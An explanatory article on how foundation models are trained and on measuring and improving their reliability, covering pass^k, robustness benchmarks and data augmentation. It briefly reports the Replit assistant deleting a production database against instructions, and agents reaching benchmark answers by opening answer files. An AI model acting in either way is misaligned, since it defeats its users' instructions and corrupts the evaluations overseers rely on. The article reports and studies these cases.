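# Training foundation models for dependable performance in realistic conditions

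## What does it mean for a foundation model to be dependable?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced the term, and its examples include the language models BERT and GPT-3. Today's chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents are built on foundation models.

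Developers mostly judge a foundation model by its average-case performance, which is its mean score on test cases that resemble the training data, usually with one attempt at each. Users need more than a good average, because they phrase requests oddly, repeat them the next day, connect the model to tools that time out, and act on answers without checking them. A dependable model (researchers more often say "reliable") still works well under these conditions and gives some warning when it won't.

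A high average does not guarantee any of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The report also notes that leading systems sometimes give inconsistent outputs for identical inputs. Part of the reason is that training works almost entirely on averages.

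### How a foundation model is trained

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. A language model receives trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is always the token that comes next. This produces a base model with wide knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward reinforces the good attempts.

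Developers at the Allen Institute for AI and partner universities released all of the data and code for their Olmo 3 model family. Most of the training time for the 32-billion-parameter version went into the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base-model stages took about 47 days, including an initial run over 5.5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning then took about nine days in total, including repeated runs to find good settings.

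Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning share one objective. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and "plain training" will do as well:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, x_i for an input, y_i for the right output, and ℓ for the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's output gets worse. For a language model, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

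Every example has the same weight, 1/n, so rare kinds of cases have little effect on the average loss. Suppose 2% of the examples come from an unusual group. A change to the model that lowers the loss by 0.1 on the other 98% and raises it by 4 on that group still lowers the average by 0.018 (0.098 minus 0.08), so plain training will make that change.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards scores a model's answers with a test instead of giving it example answers to imitate. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two such tests. For a mathematics problem, a rule compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against prepared test cases.

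A widely used algorithm for this stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *DeepSeekMath*. The model makes several rollouts, or complete attempts, at the same task: 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. Each rollout then gets a score relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

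Training makes rollouts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves much memory and computation.

If six of eight rollouts on a task succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores +0.58 and each failure −1.73. If only two succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the task provides no training signal.

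Researchers disagree about whether GRPO should divide by the standard deviation. The division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the rollouts agree, so some researchers proposed dropping it in 2025. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dropping it puts less weight on questions where a few attempts succeed and many fail, and the model may learn the most from those questions. GRPO's objective is an average over tasks with or without the division.

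### When use differs from training

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Language is a common example. Most training text is in English, and performance tends to fall when people write in languages that are less common in the data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

Some shifts do damage because the model relies on a spurious feature, an input feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. For example, a model that sorts support tickets by urgency might learn to look for capital letters because the urgent tickets in last year's training data happened to be written in them. Its average score won't reflect this problem if the test tickets are also from last year. If the company then opens an office whose customers never write in capitals, the model will put their urgent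 tickets at the bottom of the queue.

A perturbation is a smaller change to the input or the environment that should not affect the right behaviour. For example, a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or a database might return the same fields in a different order.

### Four senses of "dependable"

People use the word loosely. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, covers bias, privacy, security, uncertainty, explainability, distribution shift and hallucination (generating false statements). Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan complain in *New Paper*, a post announcing their own attempt at a definition, that the AI industry doesn't even have a good definition of reliability.

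The most usable attempt at a definition so far is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It surveys how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control treat reliability, and finds four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The paper focuses on agents, meaning models that act through tools such as databases and web browsers, and proposes twelve metrics across the four concerns. It covers natural variation and incidental faults, but not deliberate attacks.

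**Consistency** means getting the same result on repeated runs. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so their results can vary. Turning off the randomness does not remove all the variation, because the load on a server can change the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. For a task that an agent solves with probability p, Rabanser and colleagues score consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. They also compare the cost and the sequence of actions across runs. The sequence matters because an auditor may care how an agent reached its result.

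**Robustness** means stability under changed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. They compute this ratio for faults such as a tool that times out, for format changes in the environment, and for paraphrased instructions.

**Predictability** is how well a model's stated confidence indicates when it will fail. One part of it is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Calibration alone is not much use, because a model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its user can't tell which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a success has higher confidence than a failure.

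Rabanser and colleagues define **safety** narrowly, as limited harm when something does go wrong. An agent that deletes a list does more harm than one that sorts it in the wrong order, though each has failed once. They cite the AI assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. They rightly keep this score out of their overall average, because an agent that causes a catastrophe in one run out of a hundred and behaves perfectly in the rest would score 0.99.

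These measures are meant to be independent of raw capability, so that a modest model can count as reliable within its limits. As a result, a model that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score. The robustness ratio can also fall while a model improves in every condition. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% under normal conditions and from 54% to 64% under paraphrase, the ratio drops from 0.9 to 0.8. The four scores should therefore be reported alongside accuracy.

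### Two models with the same average

An average score hides consistency more completely than it hides any other sense of "dependable." Suppose model A solves every task with probability 0.7, independently on each attempt, while model B always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both have an expected score of 70% on a test with one attempt per task, so we can't use that test to distinguish them.

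Two measures can. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which an agent serves the simulated customers of a shop or an airline. For a task with c successes in n trials, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

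and both are then averages over tasks. Seven successes in ten trials, for instance, give a pass@2 of 0.93 and a pass^2 of 0.47. Over eight attempts the two models come out like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, one attempt | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@8 | above 0.999 | 0.70 |
| pass^8 | about 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Consistency of outcome, (2p − 1)² | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Most people who deal with a model directly would prefer B. Someone who gives a customer-service agent the same kind of request every day can learn which requests B handles and send the rest to a colleague, as long as the 30% that fail are recognisably similar. They can't do this with A, because any request that succeeded yesterday may fail today.

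Model A is the better choice when a trustworthy check is easy to run and failed attempts do no harm. A programmer with a good set of tests can let A try eight times, keep the version that passes, and solve almost every task, whereas eight attempts from B solve only the tasks that one attempt solves. Yao and colleagues make the same distinction between code generation and customer service.

Brooker (2026) is harsher about pass@k. A twenty-sided die lands on a given face 5% of the time, yet its pass@100 for that face is 99.4%. He argues that a large enough k can make almost anything look good, whereas a person who succeeds once in ten tries concludes that the product is junk. He makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no human waiting, which covers a fair amount of automated programming. Benchmark designers still use pass@k. *T1-Bench* (2026), a recent test of agents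 in several domains, includes both measures.

Even without a checker, repeated attempts can sometimes make a model like A more dependable. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that an early version of the model scored 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition whose problems have single answers, and 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of many sampled answers. Voting this way multiplies the computation required. It also works only when a program can compare the answers and the attempts have no lasting effects, so it can't help an agent that has already refunded the wrong order.

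Real models fall between A and B. For a mean score m, pass^k is at least m^k, as in A, and at most m, as in B. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, so its pass^8 had to lie between 2% and 61%. It was about 25%. Some of its failures were therefore on tasks it could not do, and many others were on tasks it could do but sometimes didn't. The simulated customer's wording changed from trial to trial, so pass^8 on this benchmark also partly reflects sensitivity to phrasing.

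The two models also show why "reliability-aware" training is a loose family of methods. *AIR-FM*, a 2026 AAAI workshop on the reliability of foundation models, defines the topic only by its aim, as designs and learning methods that "explicitly target dependable performance in realistic scenarios". Some methods change the training data, others the loss, the way of fine-tuning or the reward, and they do not all correct the same fault. Model A needs training that turns occasional success into regular success. Such training would not help model B, which is already perfectly consistent. Model B needs to learn new skills or, failing that, to report lower confidence on the 30% of tasks it cannot do.

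## Does dependability come by itself as models improve?

If dependability comes by itself as models improve, developers don't need to train for it separately. Raising average scores would also make models more consistent and robust, and their stated confidence more meaningful. This must be true of a perfect model, since one that solves every task is perfectly consistent and can correctly attach "100%" to every answer. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it practically irrelevant, because current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. The disagreement is about whether dependability also rises with average scores while models are still imperfect.

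### Two years of agents

The most direct evidence comes from experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 (their February preprint covered 14). The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. The first was the GAIA validation set, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

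Every agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the sampling randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and they warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. They then changed the conditions:

- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task.
- Tool calls, logins and other connections failed with probability 0.2.
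- Tools used different naming conventions and data formats.

After each task the agent also rated its own confidence.

Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, despite being more accurate.

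In the dashboard's table of scores, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when faults were injected into their tools. The agents differed more when instructions were paraphrased, with robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Oddly, this means an agent can recover from a server error and still fail when a customer words the request differently.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

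### A mistake in the consistency score

The preprint's formula for consistency of outcome was wrong. It divided the sample variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. For K runs that either succeed or fail, with an observed success rate p̂ strictly between 0 and 1, this gives

$$1-\frac{\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\hat p(1-\hat p)} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

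When the five runs on a task disagree, the result is always −0.25, which the formula clips to 0. An agent that succeeded on a task four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded three times out of five. The published number was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

Four readers noticed the problem, and the final version uses (2p̂ − 1)² instead. Four successes out of five now score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Scores ranged from about 0.30 to 0.75 in the preprint and range from 0.55 to 0.87 in the current table, but the set of models has also changed.

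The final version also blocks ways agents had been able to reach GAIA's answers, such as opening a file that contained them or visiting websites that host copies of the benchmark. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy still held after both corrections, which makes it more credible than it was in February.

### What the scores show about accuracy

The dashboard's scores also offer some support for the view that dependability improves as models do. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, so more accurate agents tend to be more reliable. But ten extra points of accuracy go with only about 0.026 of extra reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1.

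About three quarters of that slope comes from the predictability score, which partly measures accuracy. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task scores 0.35 if it succeeds 20% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time, although it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. The 15 agents' actual scores cover a similar range, from 0.43 to 0.84.

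Discrimination, which is how often confidence ranks a success above a failure, doesn't have this problem. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here are four of the 15 agents:

| Accuracy | Consistency of outcome | Discrimination | Robustness to paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

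The most accurate agent can barely distinguish its successes from its failures. The least accurate agent is more consistent than ten of the others, presumably because it fails the same tasks every time. The consistency score rewards repeated failure as much as repeated success, which may also partly explain why small models do well.

### Small changes to short questions

Short questions leave fewer chances for something to go wrong than long agent tasks, so they might be easier to answer dependably. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brittlebench*, using standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They altered the prompts without changing the right answer. To some they added typos or extra spaces between words, stray quotation marks or blank lines at the start and end (which they call padding), or a persona or emotional phrase. Other prompts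 were paraphrased by GPT-4o.

The main results cover eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change, the researchers took the variant that did the most damage. A selection of the average losses, in percentage points of accuracy:

| | Typos and spacing | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
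| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Greater capability clearly helped with padding but hardly helped with typos, where the best model in the study still lost about two thirds as much as the worst. Paraphrases were close to harmless for every model except GPT-5, a milder result than the one for agents. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrase may standardise the wording and make the question easier.

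A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any swap between two neighbours, and models a point apart can swap places by chance, so it makes the rankings sound less stable than they are. Small gaps on a leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Romanou and colleagues' split of the variance in right and wrong answers is more informative. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second comes from the same question flipping between right and wrong as its form changes. The second part would be 100% of the variance for Model A from the previous section, which solves everything 70% of the time, and none of it for Model B, which always solves the same 70%. It was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are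 upper bounds because each test ran only once, so they include ordinary run-to-run variation.

The measured loss in accuracy also depends on how a test collects answers. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added a single word to the end of a question and allowed models only one token for the answer. An irrelevant word such as "banana" cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59% to 46%. When the models could answer freely, the effects of added words were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Brittlebench asked for just the answer letter in its multiple-choice tests, so the losses it reports may be somewhat larger than users would see. However, in a separate test with typos, missing words and extra spaces, step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

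### Stronger models fail in other places

Greater capability helps models withstand some kinds of stress more than others. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded 100 grade-school math problems into 4,473 altered versions, graded by severity. She tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open-weight model Phi-4-mini, none of which is a current frontier model.

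Golsefid defines "collapse" as a model's accuracy falling below 80% of its own score on the unaltered problems. The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never collapsed under paraphrase, typos, reformatting or irrelevant text. GPT-4o mini collapsed when the problem contained irrelevant sentences or a lot of padding, and Phi-4-mini collapsed under typos. So far this is good evidence that robustness comes with ability.

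All four models collapsed when given conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild hint at the wrong operation to a fake administrator's command. The two stronger models collapsed only at the most severe level, which is closer to a deliberate attack than to ordinary use, so capability helped here too.

Greater capability did not help models detect premises that could not be true. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini detected them in only 7–8% of cases and otherwise carried out the arithmetic. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model on ordinary problems, detected them in 47%. The prompt, which asked for a numerical answer in a fixed format, may be partly to blame. But it can't be the whole explanation, because under the same prompt the models correctly declined 92–95% of problems that left out essential information. The result also depends on scores from a single language model, which no human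 checked.

### The argument that robustness follows from mastery

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, make the strongest case that dependability needs no special effort. They argue that researchers find models brittle because the tests use hard tasks, and that once a model has mastered a task, its answers stop depending on how the question is worded. They conclude that robustness may deserve less research attention because it will come as performance improves.

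One study tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) to answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each question came in 24 versions, which combined different wordings, numbers of worked examples, kinds of noise and levels of sampling randomness. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers were the same. Across all pairs of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

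That is a strong relationship. To test whether it arises simply because a model that is nearly always right keeps giving the same answer, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the models with a random baseline, the chance of 24 matching answers if each attempt succeeded independently with probability equal to the model's accuracy. At 97% accuracy, the chance of 24 successes in a row is 0.97^24, or about 48%. On IMDB, the baseline was between 33% and 54%, while the models' actual consistency was between 81% and 94%.

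This comparison shows much less than it seems to, because the baseline assumes that every model, like model A, has the same chance of success on every question. A model that always gets 90% of a dataset's questions right and guesses between two answers on the other 10% has an accuracy of 95% and a consistency of about 90%, while the baseline is 29%. The model beats the baseline by 61 points only because some questions are harder than others, which is true of every benchmark.

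Most of the 92.4% could also come from differences between datasets, since average accuracy ranges from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA. Someone choosing a model for one task cares about differences between models on the same dataset, and these can be large. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differ by about one point in accuracy, yet the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%.

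A model can also be consistent because it consistently fails, as the weakest agent in the Princeton scores did. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of questions about tables that includes FinQA, a set of financial questions. Llama 3.1 8B was the most robust model on FinQA, with a robustness score of 0.63, but its accuracy was 4%.

Models can be highly accurate on a task and still answer inconsistently. Judging film reviews is one of the easiest language tasks, and all nine models were right at least 95% of the time. Yet between 6% and 19% of the reviews, depending on the model, got different answers in different versions. The study didn't cover closed models or tool use, so its results don't directly conflict with those for agents.

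I think the modest version of the claim, that models are steadier on tasks that are easy for them, still holds. The recommendation to focus less on robustness does not follow from it.

### Above the line

Researchers studying image classifiers faced the same question years earlier. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many classifiers on ordinary test images and on images from a different source. For many of these shifts, models that were more accurate on ordinary images were also more accurate on the shifted ones, and the relationship was close to a straight line when plotted on rescaled axes.

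Effective robustness is the accuracy a model has under a shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is the trend fitted to ordinary models. If models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically get 60% on the shifted images, one that gets 68% has an effective robustness of 8 points. A model that goes from 80% to 90% ordinary accuracy and stays on the trend also does better on the shifted images, but its effective robustness doesn't increase.

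CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet and released in 2021, was far above the trend on several shifts. It differed from earlier classifiers in many ways, so the reason was unclear. Fang and colleagues (2022) tested five explanations, including the size of the training set, the use of captions and the loss function. They found that the diversity of the training images was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

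The same subtraction is useful for reading the newer studies. A strong correlation between accuracy and robustness means that robustness tends to rise as models become more accurate, but individual models can still depart from that trend. The two gpt-oss models have almost the same accuracy, so something else produced the 22-point gap between them. CLIP's history suggests that the choice of training data is one possible cause.

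### How accurate is accurate enough?

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures the gap differently. Its 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths of task a model completes 50% and 80% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. In late 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same period, had a much shorter 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes but a slightly longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Which model looks better depends on how often the user needs it to succeed.

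The two horizons average over many tasks of similar length, so they don't measure consistency. Models like A and B can therefore have the same 80% horizon.

Rabanser and colleagues expect unreliability to stop mattering only when accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, at least for agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. A company that processes 10,000 refunds a day would get 100 of them wrong at 99% accuracy and one wrong at 99.99%. Lower accuracy is acceptable where a person reviews the output, which is why coding assistants spread while they still made frequent mistakes.

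Rabanser and colleagues also explain how they might be wrong. If the trend in their February data continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't believe this will happen, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. They admit this is a guess, and two years of data on two benchmarks aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

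## Can training on altered data prepare a model for changed conditions?

CLIP owed most of its robustness to the diversity of its training images. Few developers can collect 400 million images, but any developer can alter existing data. In data augmentation, a program alters a training example, for instance by changing the brightness of a photograph or rewording a request, and keeps the label.

Every augmentation is based on the assumption that the altered feature should not affect the answer. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as "feature removal", because the more a feature is varied during training, the less the model's predictions depend on it. This helps if the feature was spurious, but the model loses information if the feature was useful.

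### A case with two features

Suppose a label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and a model predicts it from two numbers. The true feature x₁ is y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature x₂ is y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the support-ticket example, x₁ might roughly measure how serious the problem is, and x₂ how much of the ticket is in capitals.

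In the training data the spurious feature is the better predictor, because it has less noise. If the noise is normal and independent, the best linear rule weights each feature by 1 divided by its variance, which gives 1/1² = 1 for x₁ and 1/0.5² = 4 for x₂. The model therefore predicts the sign of

$$s = x_1 + 4x_2$$

When y is +1, s has a mean of 1 + 4 = 5 and a variance of 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5. The model is right whenever s is positive, so its accuracy is

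$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt{5}}\right) = \Phi(2.24) = 98.7\%$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The case y = −1 is the mirror image and has the same accuracy.

If the spurious feature reverses, so that x₂ is −y plus noise, the mean of s becomes 1 − 4 = −3 and its variance stays at 5. Accuracy falls to Φ(−3/√5) = Φ(−1.34) = 9.0%, far worse than guessing.

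To augment the data, a program randomly multiplies x₂ by +1 or −1 in each training example and leaves x₁ and y unchanged. This removes any information x₂ carried about the label, so the best rule gives it a weight of zero. The rule then uses only x₁, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so its accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1% whether x₂ is positively or negatively correlated with the label at test time.

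Developers often mix altered examples with untouched ones. If the program randomises x₂ in only half of the examples, a least-squares fit weights the features 2 to 1, and the result lies in between:

| Examples with x₂ randomised | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, x₂ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 4 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Half | 2 and 1 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| All | 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

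Colored MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, works much like this example. A digit's colour indicates its label in two of the benchmark's domains (sources of data with different characteristics) and the opposite label in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods keep high accuracy in the first two domains and do poorly in the third. Adding a training domain in which colour indicated the label less reliably, but in the usual direction, did not close the gap, while adding one in which the relationship was reversed nearly did. Extra variety therefore helps when it breaks the link between the spurious feature and the label.

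### Choosing what to randomise

Many image augmentations are generic enough to suit almost any photograph. A well-known example, *AugMix* (2019), applies randomly chosen simple operations in several separate chains and blends the results into one image. It uses separate chains because one long chain would soon degrade the picture, and it chooses operations at random because networks tend to memorise a fixed set of alterations. AugMix also penalises the model for giving different outputs to different versions of the same image.

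Generic augmentation may not alter the features that differ between places of use. Flipping a photograph left to right, for example, does not remove a distinctive tree from the background. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) propose randomising only the features known to be spurious and keeping those that vary by site but still help prediction.

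One test uses iWildCam, a dataset of photographs from fixed wildlife cameras. The model learns to identify species in photographs from 243 cameras and is then tested on photographs from cameras it has never seen. All the photographs from one camera have nearly the same background, so a model can learn to associate a particular clump of trees with a particular animal. But the background also shows the habitat, which helps identify the species. An elephant, for example, is very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest. Habitat is especially useful because the animals are often blurred or half hidden.

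Gao and colleagues cut out the animal and pasted it onto a background from another camera that had also photographed that species. This changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat. For comparison, they also pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera. The scores below are macro F1, which combines how many animals of a species the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species, and counts every species equally:

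| | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| Any background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Backgrounds where the species occurs | 50.2 | 36.5 |

The best competing method reached 33.3 on new cameras. The targeted version also raised the score on familiar cameras, so here there was no trade-off with average performance. It increased effective robustness, whereas generic augmentations only moved models along the trend line.

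Pasting onto any background produced 4.5 of the 6.3 points, so most of the gain did not depend on preserving habitat. Habitat mattered more in a test with bird calls, where the model had to recognise species in recordings from new microphones. Mixing calls into recordings from any region raised the score from 27.8 to 33.7, and using only recordings from the same region raised it to 37.8.

The largest improvement was in pathology. The Camelyon17 task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, and the stain colour differs between hospitals. Gao and colleagues varied the stain colour in the training slides without changing the shapes of the cells. Accuracy at a new hospital was 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best other method.

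These gains were for fairly small networks. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the same slides, it reached 96.0% without targeted augmentation and 97.1% with it. On the wildlife photographs, targeted augmentation raised CLIP's score from 43.5 to 45.5. Pretraining on diverse images had evidently dealt with much of the problem, so a developer who can start from such a model should expect to gain less from designing alterations by hand.

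Gao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why collecting more data from the same places is a poor substitute. They analyse a linear model trained on unlimited data from each of D sites, with p features that vary by site. Call C the avoidable error of a model that ignores all p of them. Then, on average over the choice of training sites,

$$\text{avoidable error without augmentation} \;\ge\; C\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

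whenever there are fewer sites than features. Their simulation has 5 useful features and 500 spurious ones, so with 50 sites the avoidable error is at least 90% of C. More photographs from those 50 cameras can't reduce it, since the bound already assumes an unlimited number. Generic augmentation has the same bound. With targeted augmentation, the error shrinks roughly as (log D)/D once there are many more sites than useful features.

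Randomising all p features keeps the error at C no matter how many sites there are, so in theory it looks like a bad idea. But in the simulations with few examples and few sites, it beat randomising nothing, which fits the wildlife result. A developer who can't separate the useful part of a background from the spurious part may benefit from randomising both.

### Can an algorithm find the spurious features?

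Someone has to know that stain colour is irrelevant before they can randomise it. Researchers in domain generalisation, the study of models that must work in domains absent from their training data, hoped that an algorithm could instead compare several training domains and identify the features that are reliable in all of them. One such method, CORAL, pushes the model's internal features to have the same mean and covariance in every domain. Another, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain.

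Papers reported steady progress, but they used different networks, datasets and ways of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the methods under identical conditions. Its first release covers seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including plain training on all domains pooled. For each test, the researchers hid one domain, trained on the rest and tried 20 random settings per algorithm. They repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

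Plain training averaged 67.0%. CORAL came first with 67.2%, and the other seven methods scored between 65.5% and 67.1%. On four of the datasets, plain training also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find in earlier papers.

Tuning is part of the explanation. The test domain is supposed to be unseen, so researchers shouldn't use it to choose settings, but many papers didn't explain how they had chosen theirs. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings for Colored MNIST with data from the training domains, plain training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. When they used data from the test domain instead, the scores were 58.5% and 70.2%. IRM can apparently learn to disregard colour, but only if its settings are chosen using information about how colour will mislead in the test domain, which IRM was supposed to make unnecessary.

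DomainBed is poor evidence against augmentation, though it is sometimes read as showing that nothing works. On all the datasets except the two made from handwritten digits, every algorithm trained on images with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was one reason plain training did so well. Their result concerns what specialised algorithms add once augmentation is in place.

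Later work has complicated the finding but not overturned it. *SWAD* (2021) averages a network's weights over the course of training to find solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm, and reports better results than existing methods on five benchmarks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's protocol also has gaps. For example, its problem definition does not address pretrained weights, and a pretrained network may already have seen data similar to the hidden domain.

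Researchers now start from CLIP, a pretrained model. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely CLIP matched each test image to the text of its correct label before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on other domains, accuracy was close to perfect for images that CLIP had matched well and close to zero for the worst-matched images. On the well-matched images, some methods beat a model trained on the test domain itself. On the poorly matched images, a leading recent method did slightly worse than a combination of older methods, so the methods mostly preserved what pretraining provided.

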